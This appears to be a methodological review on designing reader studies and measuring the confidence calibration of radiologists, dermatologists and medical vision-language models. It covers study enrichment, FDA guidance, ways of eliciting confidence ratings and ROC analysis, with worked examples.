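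Choosing cases because the tested model gets them wrong distorts the measurement of its calibration. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on each of 1,000 films and is right on 900 of them, so it is well calibrated. An investigator who wants hard cases keeps all 100 errors and adds 100 films that the model got right. The model is right on only half of the selected films, so it looks badly overconfident. The FDA advises against enriching a study according to the device's own performance.

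Choosing cases by the model's confidence is less harmful but still a mistake. A calibrated model should be right on 90% of its 90%-confidence films however many of them the investigator includes, but the choice changes the model's overall accuracy and AUC. For example, leaving out every low-confidence film will usually make the model look better at ranking cases than it is. Choosing by confidence also makes any comparison with radiologists or a second model unfair, because the selection depends on which films were hard for the first model.

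### How enrichment changes the readers

Weighting corrects the mix of cases but not the effect of enrichment on the readers, who report more disease when they expect more. Gallas, Chen and colleagues measured this effect in the VIPER project, reported in *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*. They ran five reader studies with mammograms of women with dense breasts, taken from a large screening trial called DMIST. Twenty radiologists took part in each study, and the researchers described its prevalence to them beforehand. The table gives the results for digital mammograms.

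| Study | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMIST, in the clinic | 0.8% | 57% | 91% | 0.78 |
| VIPER, screening mix | 10.6% | 68% | 61% | 0.70 |
| VIPER, screening mix | 26.6% | 72% | 59% | 0.72 |
| VIPER, screening mix | 45.6% | 75% | 53% | 0.71 |
| VIPER, harder healthy cases | 26.1% | 71% | 41% | 0.65 |
| VIPER, harder healthy cases | 45.2% | 75% | 36% | 0.63 |

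As prevalence rose, the radiologists recalled more women, both with and without cancer, but they ranked the cases about equally well. The AUC fell in the last two studies, where the cases were harder because nearly all the healthy women were ones for whom DMIST radiologists had wanted more tests. An investigator who fills a study with ambiguous images should expect a lower AUC than in practice.

Earlier evidence on prevalence is mixed. Gallas and colleagues cite a study of blood clots in the lung in which radiologists' AUC differed significantly between 20% and 60% prevalence. They also cite Gur and colleagues, who found no significant change in AUC but a significant shift in the ratings.

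A shift in ratings matters a good deal if the ratings are meant as probabilities, because the right probability depends on prevalence. A shadow that is four times as common in women with cancer as in women without it means an 80% chance of cancer if half the women in a study have the disease, but 31% at 10% prevalence and 3% at DMIST's 0.8%. The investigator should tell the readers and the model the same thing about prevalence and report it. If the claim is about clinical practice, the investigator also has to convert the probabilities to the real prevalence, as in this example.

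The gap between DMIST and VIPER is too large for prevalence alone to explain. In the clinic, radiologists could look at a woman's earlier mammograms, and their decisions affected her care. VIPER's radiologists had only the current images and knew that nothing depended on their answers, which may have made them less vigilant. In DMIST, digital mammography had a much higher AUC than film for women with dense breasts (0.78 against 0.68), but in VIPER film had a slightly higher AUC. Gallas and colleagues attribute this reversal to different statistical methods and image processing. They no longer had the software that originally prepared the digital images, and nobody had calibrated the monitors. A laboratory result about a model's confidence could depend on such details, so it needs checking in the clinic before anyone relies on it there.

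### Ambiguous images and bad images

Readers may also disagree because an image is blurred, or seem to be wrong because it is mislabeled. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, studied a set of images in which all these problems are possible. They trained five types of neural network to sort magnified photographs of skin lesions into eight diagnoses, and found 823 images that every network misclassified. To test whether this could be a coincidence, they randomly shuffled each network's errors among the images 100,000 times. After a shuffle, all five networks typically shared no more than three errors.

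Six dermatologists, each with over 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of the difficult images and 80 controls that every network had classified correctly. They did not see the labels. Where most of them agreed on a diagnosis, it matched the label on 29.6% of the difficult images and 66.2% of the controls.

Some of those matches would have happened by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the diagnoses and labels were unrelated but the mix of diseases in each stayed the same. Melanoma was the most common label among the difficult images, and the dermatologists often answered melanoma, so unrelated answers would have matched about 23% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.296 − 0.231) / (1 − 0.231), or 0.08. The controls had a more even mix of diseases, with chance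 agreement of about 13% and a kappa of 0.61.

Poor image quality explains only a small part of this difference. The dermatologists had trouble with 18 of the 270 images because the images were blurred or otherwise poor. Even if all 18 were in the difficult group, they would make up less than 10% of it, and the researchers say they excluded such images from the analysis. The paper's abstract calls image quality a primary driver of the shared errors, which seems too strong. Its conclusion says that quality partially explains them, which fits the numbers better.

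Wrong labels are harder to rule out. If a label is wrong, a network and a dermatologist who recognise the lesion will both appear mistaken. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the label for only 254 of the images that every network missed. Pathologists had confirmed 245 of these by examining tissue, although pathologists often disagree about early melanoma. The other labels come from collections that report high rates of confirmation by pathology.

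If the images are ambiguous, dermatologists should disagree with one another as well as with the labels. They disagreed with one another more on the difficult images. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.275 for these and 0.456 for the controls. But the dermatologists still agreed with one another somewhat on images where they hardly agreed with the labels. For example, 14 of the difficult images with a majority diagnosis were labelled basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The majority never chose it, and picked one of two other conditions on 11 of the 14. Some of these lesions may look like something else. Such images are misleading rather than ambiguous, and a panel's vote share can't identify them.

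The study therefore supports the view that some images are hard for both people and networks, but it doesn't show how many are ambiguous. The controls were images that every network got right, so they were probably easier than average, which exaggerates their contrast with the difficult images. The kappas also leave out 38 of the difficult images and 6 of the controls, mostly, it seems, because the dermatologists reached no clear majority on them. These may have been the most ambiguous images.

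A study of confidence can separate these problems better by asking each reader whether the image is good enough to judge and how sure they are of the answer. Automatic screening for blur is not yet a good substitute. At one setting, the blur score that Cino and colleagues tested caught 83% of the poor images but also rejected 37% of the good ones. Poor images can stay in the study as a separate group, since a model will receive such images in practice and should be less confident about them. The study should remove duplicates, because counting one lesion twice makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Cino and colleagues found several photographs of the same lesion in their data.

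### Choosing the readers and dividing the work

The FDA warns that a few readers with similar training, such as colleagues from one clinic, may not represent the wider population of readers. Hillis and Schartz (2018) recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* if the result is meant to apply to other readers. If a study has fewer than four, they advise limiting the conclusion to the readers in the study.

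The FDA also asks companies to keep the panel that sets the reference standard separate from the readers under comparison. This prevents readers from getting inflated scores by being compared with a standard that includes their own votes. A study of ambiguous images therefore needs two groups of experts, which is expensive. If there aren't enough experts for both, the leave-one-out comparison is a reasonable fallback.

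In the simplest reading plan, called fully crossed, every reader reads every case. This plan gives the most precise result for a given number of readers and cases, but it takes a lot of reading. In a split-plot plan, the investigator divides the readers and the cases into groups, and each group of readers reads only its own cases. VIPER used four groups of five radiologists.

Splitting saves work because readings of the same case are correlated. If 19 radiologists have already missed a faint tumour, the twentieth will probably miss it too, so the investigator would learn more by showing that radiologist a different case. *Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies* (Chen, Gong and Gallas, 2018) shows mathematically that a split-plot study can reach the same statistical power as a fully crossed one with fewer readings, but it needs more cases with a verified diagnosis.

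Gallas reports that in VIPER's lowest-prevalence study, each of 20 radiologists read 154 of the 308 cancer-free cases with each technique. These 3,080 readings per technique gave specificity a standard error of 0.040. Gallas estimates that a fully crossed study of the same 308 cases would have doubled the readings to 6,160 and lowered the standard error only to 0.039. The standard error of the AUC was 0.023, compared with an estimated 0.041 for the fully crossed plan, though the split-plot study also had 80 cancers instead of 30. The VIPER team ran five studies with the resources that two fully crossed studies would have needed.

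Gallas's rules of thumb limit how far the cases can be split among readers. Each reader should read at least 20 positive and 20 negative cases, so that the investigator can estimate that reader's performance, and at least three readers should read each case. Three readings are far too few to measure how experts divide on an ambiguous image, so a sensible compromise is to split the cases among the readers under comparison but have the whole panel judge every case. The model can also read every case, since extra model readings usually cost little.

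### Blinding, order and equal information

Readers should not know the reference standard, the other readers' answers or, unless the study is about AI assistance, the model's answer. VIPER's radiologists also did not know the patients' ages, histories or original screening scores. Each reader should see the cases in a different random order, so that tiredness or familiarity with the task doesn't always affect the same images. Readers should not go back and change earlier answers. The website that Cino and colleagues used allowed this, so a dermatologist could have revised a diagnosis after seeing similar lesions.

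If a reader sees the same case twice, for example with two techniques, memory of the first reading can influence the second. A washout period between the two sessions gives the reader time to forget. The FDA recommends at least four weeks, though this is more a convention than a measured threshold because there is little direct evidence on how much radiologists remember. In VIPER, the shortest gap was 27 days and the median was about seven weeks. Each radiologist read half the cases on film and half digitally in the first session, then swapped in the second, so that neither technique always came first. With a model, the investigator can start a new session for each case to keep earlier images and answers out of the model's input.

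The readers and the model should also have the same information. The dermatologists in the skin study could see patient data and enlarge the photographs, while the networks had only the images. If a radiologist can zoom in on a film but the model's software shrinks it first, the model may be unsure about a nodule only because it never received the detail. An investigator may reasonably want to test the model as hospitals would use it, with whatever information it normally gets, but the result can't then show whether the model or the radiologist is the better judge of an image.

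### How many readers and cases

A sample-size calculation starts with the smallest difference worth detecting, the significance level and the power, which is the chance of detecting that difference if it is real. It also needs estimates, preferably from a pilot study, of how much the difference between the techniques varies from reader to reader, how much the scores depend on which cases the study includes, and how strongly the scores are correlated because they come from the same cases.

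Hillis and Schartz work through an example with their free software. Their pilot data come from a study in which five radiologists looked for aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, on two kinds of MRI scan. There were 114 patients, 45 of whom had a dissection. The AUCs differed by 0.044, with a 95% confidence interval from just below 0 to 0.088, so the study could neither establish a difference nor rule out a large one. For a new, fully crossed study with 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05 at the 5% significance level, the software gives these requirements:

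| Readers | Cases | Total readings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Over 2,000 | Over 12,000 |
| 5 | 213 | 2,130 |
| 6 | 170 | 2,040 |
| 8 | 134 | 2,144 |

Using eight readers instead of five reduces the number of patients needed from 213 to 134, with almost the same amount of reading. With only three readers, even 2,000 patients aren't enough, because more patients can't make up for knowing so little about how readers vary. If the investigator limits the conclusion to the five radiologists in the study, 126 patients are enough instead of 213. All these figures assume the same proportion of diseased patients as in the pilot.

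This calculation is for comparing AUCs, so a test of calibration needs a separate one. Suppose a model is right on 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence. To estimate that rate to within about 5 percentage points, the investigator needs about 73 such answers. If the model gives 95% confidence on only a fifth of divided films, the study needs 365 divided films. If one film in five is divided, as in the earlier example, the first readers must sort about 1,825 films to find them.

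### What the FDA expects

The 2022 guidance appears to be the FDA's newest on reader studies for imaging AI. It is not binding, and it covers software that points out possible abnormalities but not software that only diagnoses them or sorts urgent cases. The FDA recommends an MRMC study, usually one that compares readers with and without the software. It also recommends that the company fix the hypothesis, the measures of success and the analysis in advance, and justify the numbers of readers and cases. The FDA prefers a measure based on the ROC curve as part of the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary results. It recommends basing sensitivity and specificity on an explicit clinical decision, such as whether to recall the patient, rather than on a cut-off the investigator later applies to the ratings.

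The FDA also asks for confidence intervals that account for variation among readers and cases and, where appropriate, for uncertainty in the reference standard. It discourages companies from testing a retrained algorithm on the same cases, because developers may gradually tune the algorithm to those cases. A company that does reuse cases should keep them away from its developers and limit how often it uses each one.

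The Australian company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to let firms with a cleared radiology product add new capabilities without a new application if they studied the software after release (Carey, *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*). The FDA refused in September 2026. According to the Taiwanese news report *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026), four kinds of radiology AI still need clearance before sale, which a company typically gets by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.

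The rules for vision-language models are less settled. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to evaluate them before they are sold. The 2022 guidance was written for older kinds of software and includes no test of whether a device's stated confidence is calibrated, so a company could follow all of its advice on reader studies without learning whether a stated confidence of 95% is reliable on images that radiologists disagree about.

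## Collecting confidence ratings from readers and models

For a yes-or-no question, an investigator can convert a reader's confidence in an answer, c, into the probability that the finding is present. That probability is c when the answer is "present" and 1 − c when it is "absent".

Suppose a reader answers "present" with 60% confidence on one film, "absent" with 55% on a second and "absent" with 95% on a third. The reader's probabilities of an opacity are then 60%, 45% and 5%. An investigator who forgot to convert the ratings would rank the third film as the most suspicious, when it is the least.

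The conversion works only if readers choose the answer they think is more likely, and clinical decisions often don't follow that rule. A radiologist may recall a woman with a 10% chance of cancer because missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an extra scan. That radiologist could be 95% sure that recall is the right decision while still putting the chance of cancer at 10%. The question should therefore be about how likely the finding is, rather than whether the decision is right.

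The conversion also fails when readers can name any diagnosis. Suppose a model answers "melanoma" with 40% confidence on one photograph and "haemangioma" with 55% on another. The chance of melanoma on the second photograph could be anything from 0% to 45%, so the investigator can't tell which photograph is more likely to show melanoma. Conventional ROC analysis covers only two alternatives, and Metz's *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* describes generalised forms for more than two. A simpler solution is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each important condition. The investigator can also ask readers to divide 100% among a fixed list of conditions.

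### Rating scales

A typical five-point scale runs from "definitely absent" through "unsure" to "definitely present". It is quick to use and good enough for ranking cases, but its points have no agreed probabilities. A 3 means 60% if the investigator divides the rating by five, but 50% if the investigator spaces the points evenly from 0% to 100%. A model that is right on 55% of the answers it rates 3 would be overconfident by the first rule and underconfident by the second.

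Radiologists routinely sort breast imaging findings into the categories of BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. *Tumor-derived EV miRNA signatures surpass total EV miRNA in supplementing mammography* lists them as 1 (negative), 2 (benign), 3 (probably benign), 4a to 4c (low, intermediate and moderate suspicion) and 5 (highly suggestive of malignancy). Category 0 means that the assessment is incomplete, and category 6 is for cancers already confirmed by biopsy, so neither belongs on a scale of probability.

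The other categories combine the probability of cancer with what the doctor should do next. Category 3 is for lesions with at most a 2% chance of cancer and usually leads to an early follow-up scan. Category 4 is for lesions with a 2% to 95% chance and usually leads to a biopsy. Unless the radiologist uses the subdivisions, a lesion with a 5% chance of cancer gets the same rating as one with a 90% chance. A radiologist might also move a lesion from 3 to 4 because the patient is unlikely to come back for the follow-up, even though the chance of cancer is the same.

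Nishikawa, Jiang and Metz (2010), in *Rating scales for observer performance studies*, compared BI-RADS with a nine-point scale. Two of their radiologists used only categories 0, 1 and 2, three used the full BI-RADS scale, and another three used categories 3 to 5 sparingly. The two scales gave similar AUCs, but the confidence intervals were substantially narrower with the nine-point scale. BI-RADS is more familiar, though, and a study can collect both kinds of rating. In *Dual-energy contrast-enhanced digital mammography*, readers gave each finding a BI-RADS category and also scored the probability of cancer on a seven-point scale, which kept the clinical decision separate from the confidence rating.

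Readers may not use most of a 0–100 scale, even though it looks more precise than one with fewer points. Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015) found in *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* that readers' confidence scores in a study of bowel CT scans fell into two clusters.

Language models also tend to reuse a few confidence ratings. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 while answering text questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 reported 95 most often and was right on 85% of the questions it gave that rating.

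Dai and Wang also tried other scales and found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best on a 0–20 scale and worst on a 0–5 scale, though 0–20 was only modestly better than 0–100. On their measure of efficiency, where 1 means confidence captures all the available information, GPT-5.2 scored 0.84 on the 0–5 scale, 0.95 on 0–20 and 0.92 on 0–100. The questions did not involve images, so the best scale for radiology might be different, but the result is a reason to be careful about giving a model only a radiologist's five-point scale.

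### Four ways to get a confidence from a model

An investigator can estimate a model's confidence by asking it for a numerical rating, reading the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer, running it repeatedly on the same image to see how often its answers match, or training a separate estimator to predict when it is right.

| Method | Access needed | Common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | Text output | Almost the same high number on every case |
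| Token probabilities | The probability of each possible output token | Extreme values even when the model is often wrong |
| Agreement across runs | Text output from many runs | A mistake repeated on every run looks like certainty |
| Trained estimator | Labelled cases, and often the model's internal values | It learns the faults of its labels and may not suit new patients |

A stated number is the easiest confidence rating to get, and often the least informative. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) tested MedGemma, Google's open medical model, on microscope images of small patches of bowel tissue. MedGemma's expected calibration error was 0.553. This measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, giving larger groups more weight.

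The researchers then used about 8,000 other patches to learn a correction, which reduced the error on the test patches to about 0.01. The correction did this by replacing every stated confidence from 95 to 100 with 41%, roughly the model's overall accuracy. The corrected confidence was accurate on average but useless for deciding when to trust the model on a patch.

A study also has to check whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure is AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, tested four small open models on 1,179 closed questions about medical images. The average AUC of the models' stated confidence ranged from 0.49 to 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

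Changing the prompt did not reliably help. Warning models that they would be punished for confident mistakes made calibration slightly worse in three of the four. Du and colleagues had more success challenging each model's answer and giving the exchange to a second language model, which set a new confidence. This cut one medical model's calibration error from 44% to 26%, but its AUC rose only from 0.49 to 0.55, so most of the benefit came from lowering confidence overall rather than from distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

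Token probabilities come from an earlier step in the process. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and gives every possible next token a probability. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how to use the first token of a yes-or-no answer. The investigator adds up the probabilities for each spelling of "yes" and of "no", then calculates

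P(Yes) = P_yes / (P_yes + P_no).

If the model assigns a probability of 3% to "yes" and 57% to "no", P(Yes) is 0.03 / 0.60, or 5%. This is the model's probability that the finding is present, so its confidence in its answer of "no" is 95%.

The researchers applied the method to 864 chest radiographs, half of which showed a pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse). MedGemma's average confidence was 99.2%, but its accuracy was 66.3% and it missed 62% of the pneumothoraces. Another medical model, Lingshu, had an average confidence of 84.1% and an accuracy of 76.7%. Token probabilities can evidently be useful or badly misleading depending on the model, so each model should be tested separately.

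Some companies don't release token probabilities for their models. Token probabilities are also harder to use for open diagnosis, because a model can phrase the same diagnosis in several ways and divide its probability among them. If a model reasons at length before it answers, the final token may have a probability near 100% because the reasoning has already stated the conclusion, even if a second run would reach a different one.

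A model can avoid the phrasing problem by scoring a fixed list of answers instead of writing free text, as the medical model in *MedJev* (2026) does. On 36,286 test examples, its calibration error was 6.2%. Its accuracy was 62% overall and 93% on the 14% of examples where it was most confident, so its confidence helped identify the reliable answers.

### Repeated runs on ultrasound cases

Measuring how often a model's answers agree across repeated runs requires no special access to the model. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared this agreement with the models' stated confidence on 94 multiple-choice quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Every case included ultrasound, and some also had CT, MRI or other images. Four models each answered every case 20 times,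 giving a confidence rating from 0% to 100% each time.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of runs that give the most common answer. It doesn't depend on how the other runs divide, so five runs that answer AAABB and five that answer AAABC both score 60%. Han and colleagues also used a measure based on entropy, which is 1 when every run agrees and 0 when the runs divide evenly among all five options. The formula is 1 − H / log₂ 5, where H is the sum of −p log₂ p over the options and p is the share of runs that choose each one. On this measure, AAABB scores 0.58 and AAABC scores 0.41.

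A third measure, the Top Weighted Score, multiplies the share of runs in which the model chooses an option by its average stated confidence in those runs, and takes the highest result across the options. If the model chooses A in 12 of 20 runs with an average confidence of 80%, A scores 0.6 × 80, or 48. If it chooses B in the other eight with an average confidence of 90%, B scores 0.4 × 90, or 36, so the final score is 48.

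The table shows how well three of the measures separated right answers from wrong ones, and the calibration error of two of them.

| Model | Correct (most common answer) | AUC, first stated confidence | AUC, share of runs | AUC, Top Weighted Score | Calibration error, first stated confidence | Calibration error, Top Weighted Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
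| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Repeated runs clearly helped with Gemini 3 Pro, whose first stated confidence was close to useless. For the other three models, the AUCs are too close to show which confidence measure is best, because with 94 cases the confidence intervals extend about 0.1 either way. Han and colleagues prefer the Top Weighted Score, but they devised it after seeing the data and note that it needs testing on new cases. Its better calibration may also be partly automatic, because the score multiplies two numbers below 1, which lowers confidence, and lowering an overconfident model's confidence usually improves its calibration.

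Agreement across runs can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Gemini 3 Pro was the most consistent of the four, but its most common answer over 20 runs was correct in 68 cases, compared with 70 for its first answer. Han and colleagues suggest that its errors were consistent too, so more runs could not correct them.

About ten runs were enough for stable results. Ten runs took an average of 16 minutes per case with GPT-5 and about one minute with GPT-4o. Sixteen minutes is practical in a study but could be too slow for a hospital. The reference standard was the quiz's official answer, so the experiment measured confidence on hard questions rather than on images that experts still disagreed about.

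### Training a model to state its confidence

An investigator with labelled cases can train the confidence itself. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, did this with a small version of MedGemma that writes reports on chest radiographs. Their method, ConRad, has the model finish each report with a confidence from 0 to 10, which they rescale to a number p between 0 and 1. Another language model compares the report with the radiologist's original and gives it a score s, also from 0 to 1. The model being trained then receives a reward proportional to

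s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p).

This reward is highest when p equals s. Suppose a report's score is 0.3. A stated confidence of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.3 × log 0.9 + 0.7 × log 0.1, or about −1.64 with natural logarithms, while a confidence of 0.3 gives about −0.61. If the score varies among reports that the model can't tell apart, the best p is their average score. The training was meant to leave the reports unchanged, so it changed only how the model chose its confidence.

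The researchers compared ConRad with other methods on the same kind of report. One trains a probe, a small separate network, to predict the score from the model's internal values. In another, called the "probability of 'true'", the model judges whether its finished report is true or false, and the investigator reads the token probabilities.

| Method | Calibration error | Correlation with report score |
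|---|---|---|
| Stated number, no training | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Average token probability | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Agreement across repeated reports | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Trained probe | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| ConRad | 0.11 | 0.43 |

The correlations are more informative than the calibration errors. The reports scored only about 0.25 on average, so a model that stated 25% for every report would have almost no calibration error. Token probabilities and agreement across reports had correlations nearly as high as the probe's, so they ranked the reports about as well, and their main weakness was that their values were poorly scaled. ConRad improved both correlation and calibration error.

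ConRad also reduced calibration error from 0.31 to 0.03 on a second collection of chest radiographs not used in training. The evidence from doctors is weaker. Three clinicians rated every sentence of 50 reports, and the correlation between ConRad's confidence and their average ratings was 0.27, compared with 0.07 before training. The paper's abstract describes the confidence as well aligned with clinicians' judgement, which seems too strong for that result. The model learned to predict another model's comparison with a single radiologist's report, so mistakes in either would carry over to its confidence.

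Asking for confidence can also change the answer. When the researchers prompted the untrained model to add a confidence number to its report, the average report score fell from 0.28 to 0.26. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) avoids this by keeping the original answer fixed and asking for confidence in a follow-up message, which shows the model the image question and its proposed answer and requests a number from 0 to 100. The researchers also averaged the results from four wordings of the request to reduce the effect of any one wording.

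### Models and dermatologists on the same scale

Radiology studies rarely ask a model and its human readers for confidence on the same scale. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, by Rian Dolphin and Laura Knowles, did so in dermatology. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on photographs patients had taken of their own skin, mostly with phones. The dermatologists in the original data set had each listed up to three diagnoses per case and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5. Dolphin and Knowles instructed the models to do the same.

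The researchers studied confidence on all 318 gradable cases, and compared diagnoses on the 78 where they could trace the diagnoses to individual dermatologists. They left out each of the three dermatologists in turn and scored both that dermatologist and the models against the other two, which gave 234 comparisons. Each model could list only as many diagnoses as the dermatologist it was compared with.

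On the strictest test, the first diagnosis had to match the top diagnosis of the other two dermatologists combined. The dermatologists matched 28.6% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 29.1%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 21.8% and GPT-4o-mini 17.1%. On the most lenient test, at least one listed diagnosis had to appear on either dermatologist's list. The dermatologists scored 74.4% on this test and Gemini scored 68.4%. So the best model was roughly as good as one dermatologist or slightly worse, depending on the test. Claude's results are probably a little too low, because about a tenth of its diagnoses used wording that the researchers couldn't match to the data set's categories, and these counted as wrong.

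The models' confidence in their first diagnosis hardly varied. Mean ratings were 4.1 to 4.2, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5. A model that answered 4 on 85% of cases and 5 on the rest would produce about the same figures. The models' confidence was also only weakly correlated with the dermatologists' average confidence in their own first choices, with correlations of 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude.

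The dermatologists' average is an imprecise measure of how hard a case is, which would weaken the correlation. But even if half the variation in that average were noise, correcting for it would raise the correlation only from 0.18 to about 0.25. A low correlation doesn't prove that the models were wrong to be confident, since a model could recognise a condition that puzzles dermatologists. Given how accurate these models were, though, this is unlikely to explain much of the low correlation.

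The models were also overconfident across all the diagnoses they listed, even by a generous standard. When GPT-4o-mini rated its confidence in a diagnosis 5 out of 5, at least one of the three dermatologists had listed it 47% of the time. For Gemini, the figure was 67%.

Diagnoses with higher ratings matched more often, but the researchers pooled first, second and third choices, so this pattern doesn't show that the ratings distinguished difficult patients from easy ones. A model that always rated its first choice 4 and its third choice 2 would produce the same pattern.

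Dolphin and Knowles tested cheap and mid-priced models. They left out the same companies' flagships, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because of cost and access, and they describe their results as a floor on what AI can do.

Leading models still made many highly confident misdiagnoses on RadLE 2.0, a radiology benchmark whose models include Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On 200 text questions, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that two of 15 frontier models had better-calibrated confidence than the human tester, but that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Investigators therefore can't assume that one model's result will apply to its successor.

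A model may also describe its uncertainty better than it rates it. *AcuityBench* (2026) tested how well models judge the urgency of a patient's condition. On 20 of its most ambiguous cases, a physician agreed with GPT-5.4's final label only half the time, but rated its account of the uncertainty at least 4 out of 5 every time. Although this was one physician's opinion and the task was not reading images, the result is a reason to keep the model's written explanation as well as its confidence rating.

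### A protocol for collecting the ratings

These results suggest the following procedure for a study with a yes-or-no finding:

1. Ask readers and the model for the probability that the finding is present, in the same words, and explain what the two ends of the scale mean. Tell the readers that, unlike in a classic reader study, their ratings will count as probabilities.
2. Use the readers' own scale for the model too. If that scale has only five points, collect a second set of model ratings on a 0–20 scale in separate sessions, to check whether the short scale is hiding differences between cases.
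3. Get the answer first and the confidence second, without allowing the answer to change.
4. Offer an explicit way to abstain. A rating of 50% means that the evidence is balanced, while an abstention may mean that the film is too blurred to judge. Ask for a best guess as well, so that the analysis can include or exclude these cases.
5. Run the model at least ten times on each case, in a new session each time, and keep every result. Decide beforehand whether the test is of a single run, which is what a doctor would normally see, or of the combined runs.
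6. Before the test, fix the model version, the prompt, the image size, the patient information and any settings for randomness or length of reasoning. Also fix a rule for answers that the software cannot read.

The investigator can try out prompts and settings on a few pilot cases, but should keep those cases out of the final test. Small choices can change the result. When Dolphin and Knowles added details such as the patient's age and symptoms, Claude's score on the most lenient test rose by 7 percentage points and Gemini's fell by 4. An investigator who made that choice after seeing the scores could make either model look better than it is. The investigator should also fit any correction of the confidence ratings to separate cases and then keep it fixed.

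## Turning confidence ratings into ROC curves

The investigator draws an ROC curve from graded ratings by treating each rating in turn as the threshold for calling a case positive. Suppose a reader rates 100 chest films from 1 ("opacity definitely absent") to 5 ("opacity definitely present"), and half of them show an opacity according to the reference standard.

| Rating | Films with an opacity | Films without | True-positive rate at this rating or higher | False-positive rate at this rating or higher |
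|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 3 | 20/50 = 0.40 | 3/50 = 0.06 |
| 4 | 14 | 5 | 34/50 = 0.68 | 8/50 = 0.16 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 42/50 = 0.84 | 16/50 = 0.32 |
| 2 | 5 | 14 | 47/50 = 0.94 | 30/50 = 0.60 |
| 1 | 3 | 20 | 50/50 = 1 | 50/50 = 1 |

If only a 5 counts as positive, the reader finds 20 of the 50 opacities and raises 3 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 4 adds the films rated 4 to these counts, and so on. The first four rows give the interior operating points. The last row is always (1, 1), because every film counts as positive at the lowest threshold. Straight lines from (0, 0) through these points form the empirical ROC curve, and the area beneath it is 0.012 + 0.054 + 0.122 + 0.249 + 0.388, or about 0.825.

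AUC is also the probability that the reader rates a random film with the finding above a random film without it, with ties split evenly. The 50 films with an opacity and the 50 without form 2,500 pairs. The film with the opacity has the higher rating in 1,900 pairs, the lower rating in 276 and the same rating in 324. Counting each tie as half a success gives 2,062 out of 2,500, which is again 0.825.

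Ratings alone don't show which films a reader would report as abnormal, since some readers would act on a 3 and others only on a 4. *Chapter 4 Ratings Paradigm*, from an online textbook by Dev Chakraborty, recommends asking first whether the case is diseased and then whether confidence in that answer is low, medium or high. The two answers together make a six-point scale, and the first answer marks the reader's threshold.

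### The binormal model

Straight lines between a few operating points usually run a little below the curve that a finer scale would produce. The binormal model fits a smooth curve instead. It assumes that each film causes some level of suspicion in the reader, and that the reader turns this into a rating by comparing it with fixed cut-offs. Suspicion follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for films without the finding, and another with mean μ and standard deviation σ for films with it. The curve is then

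TPR = Φ(a + b Φ⁻¹(FPR)), with a = μ/σ and b = 1/σ,

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The area is Φ(a / √(1 + b²)). The table above is symmetrical, so its best fit has σ = 1. The fitted a is about 1.4 and the AUC is about 0.84, slightly above the empirical 0.825.

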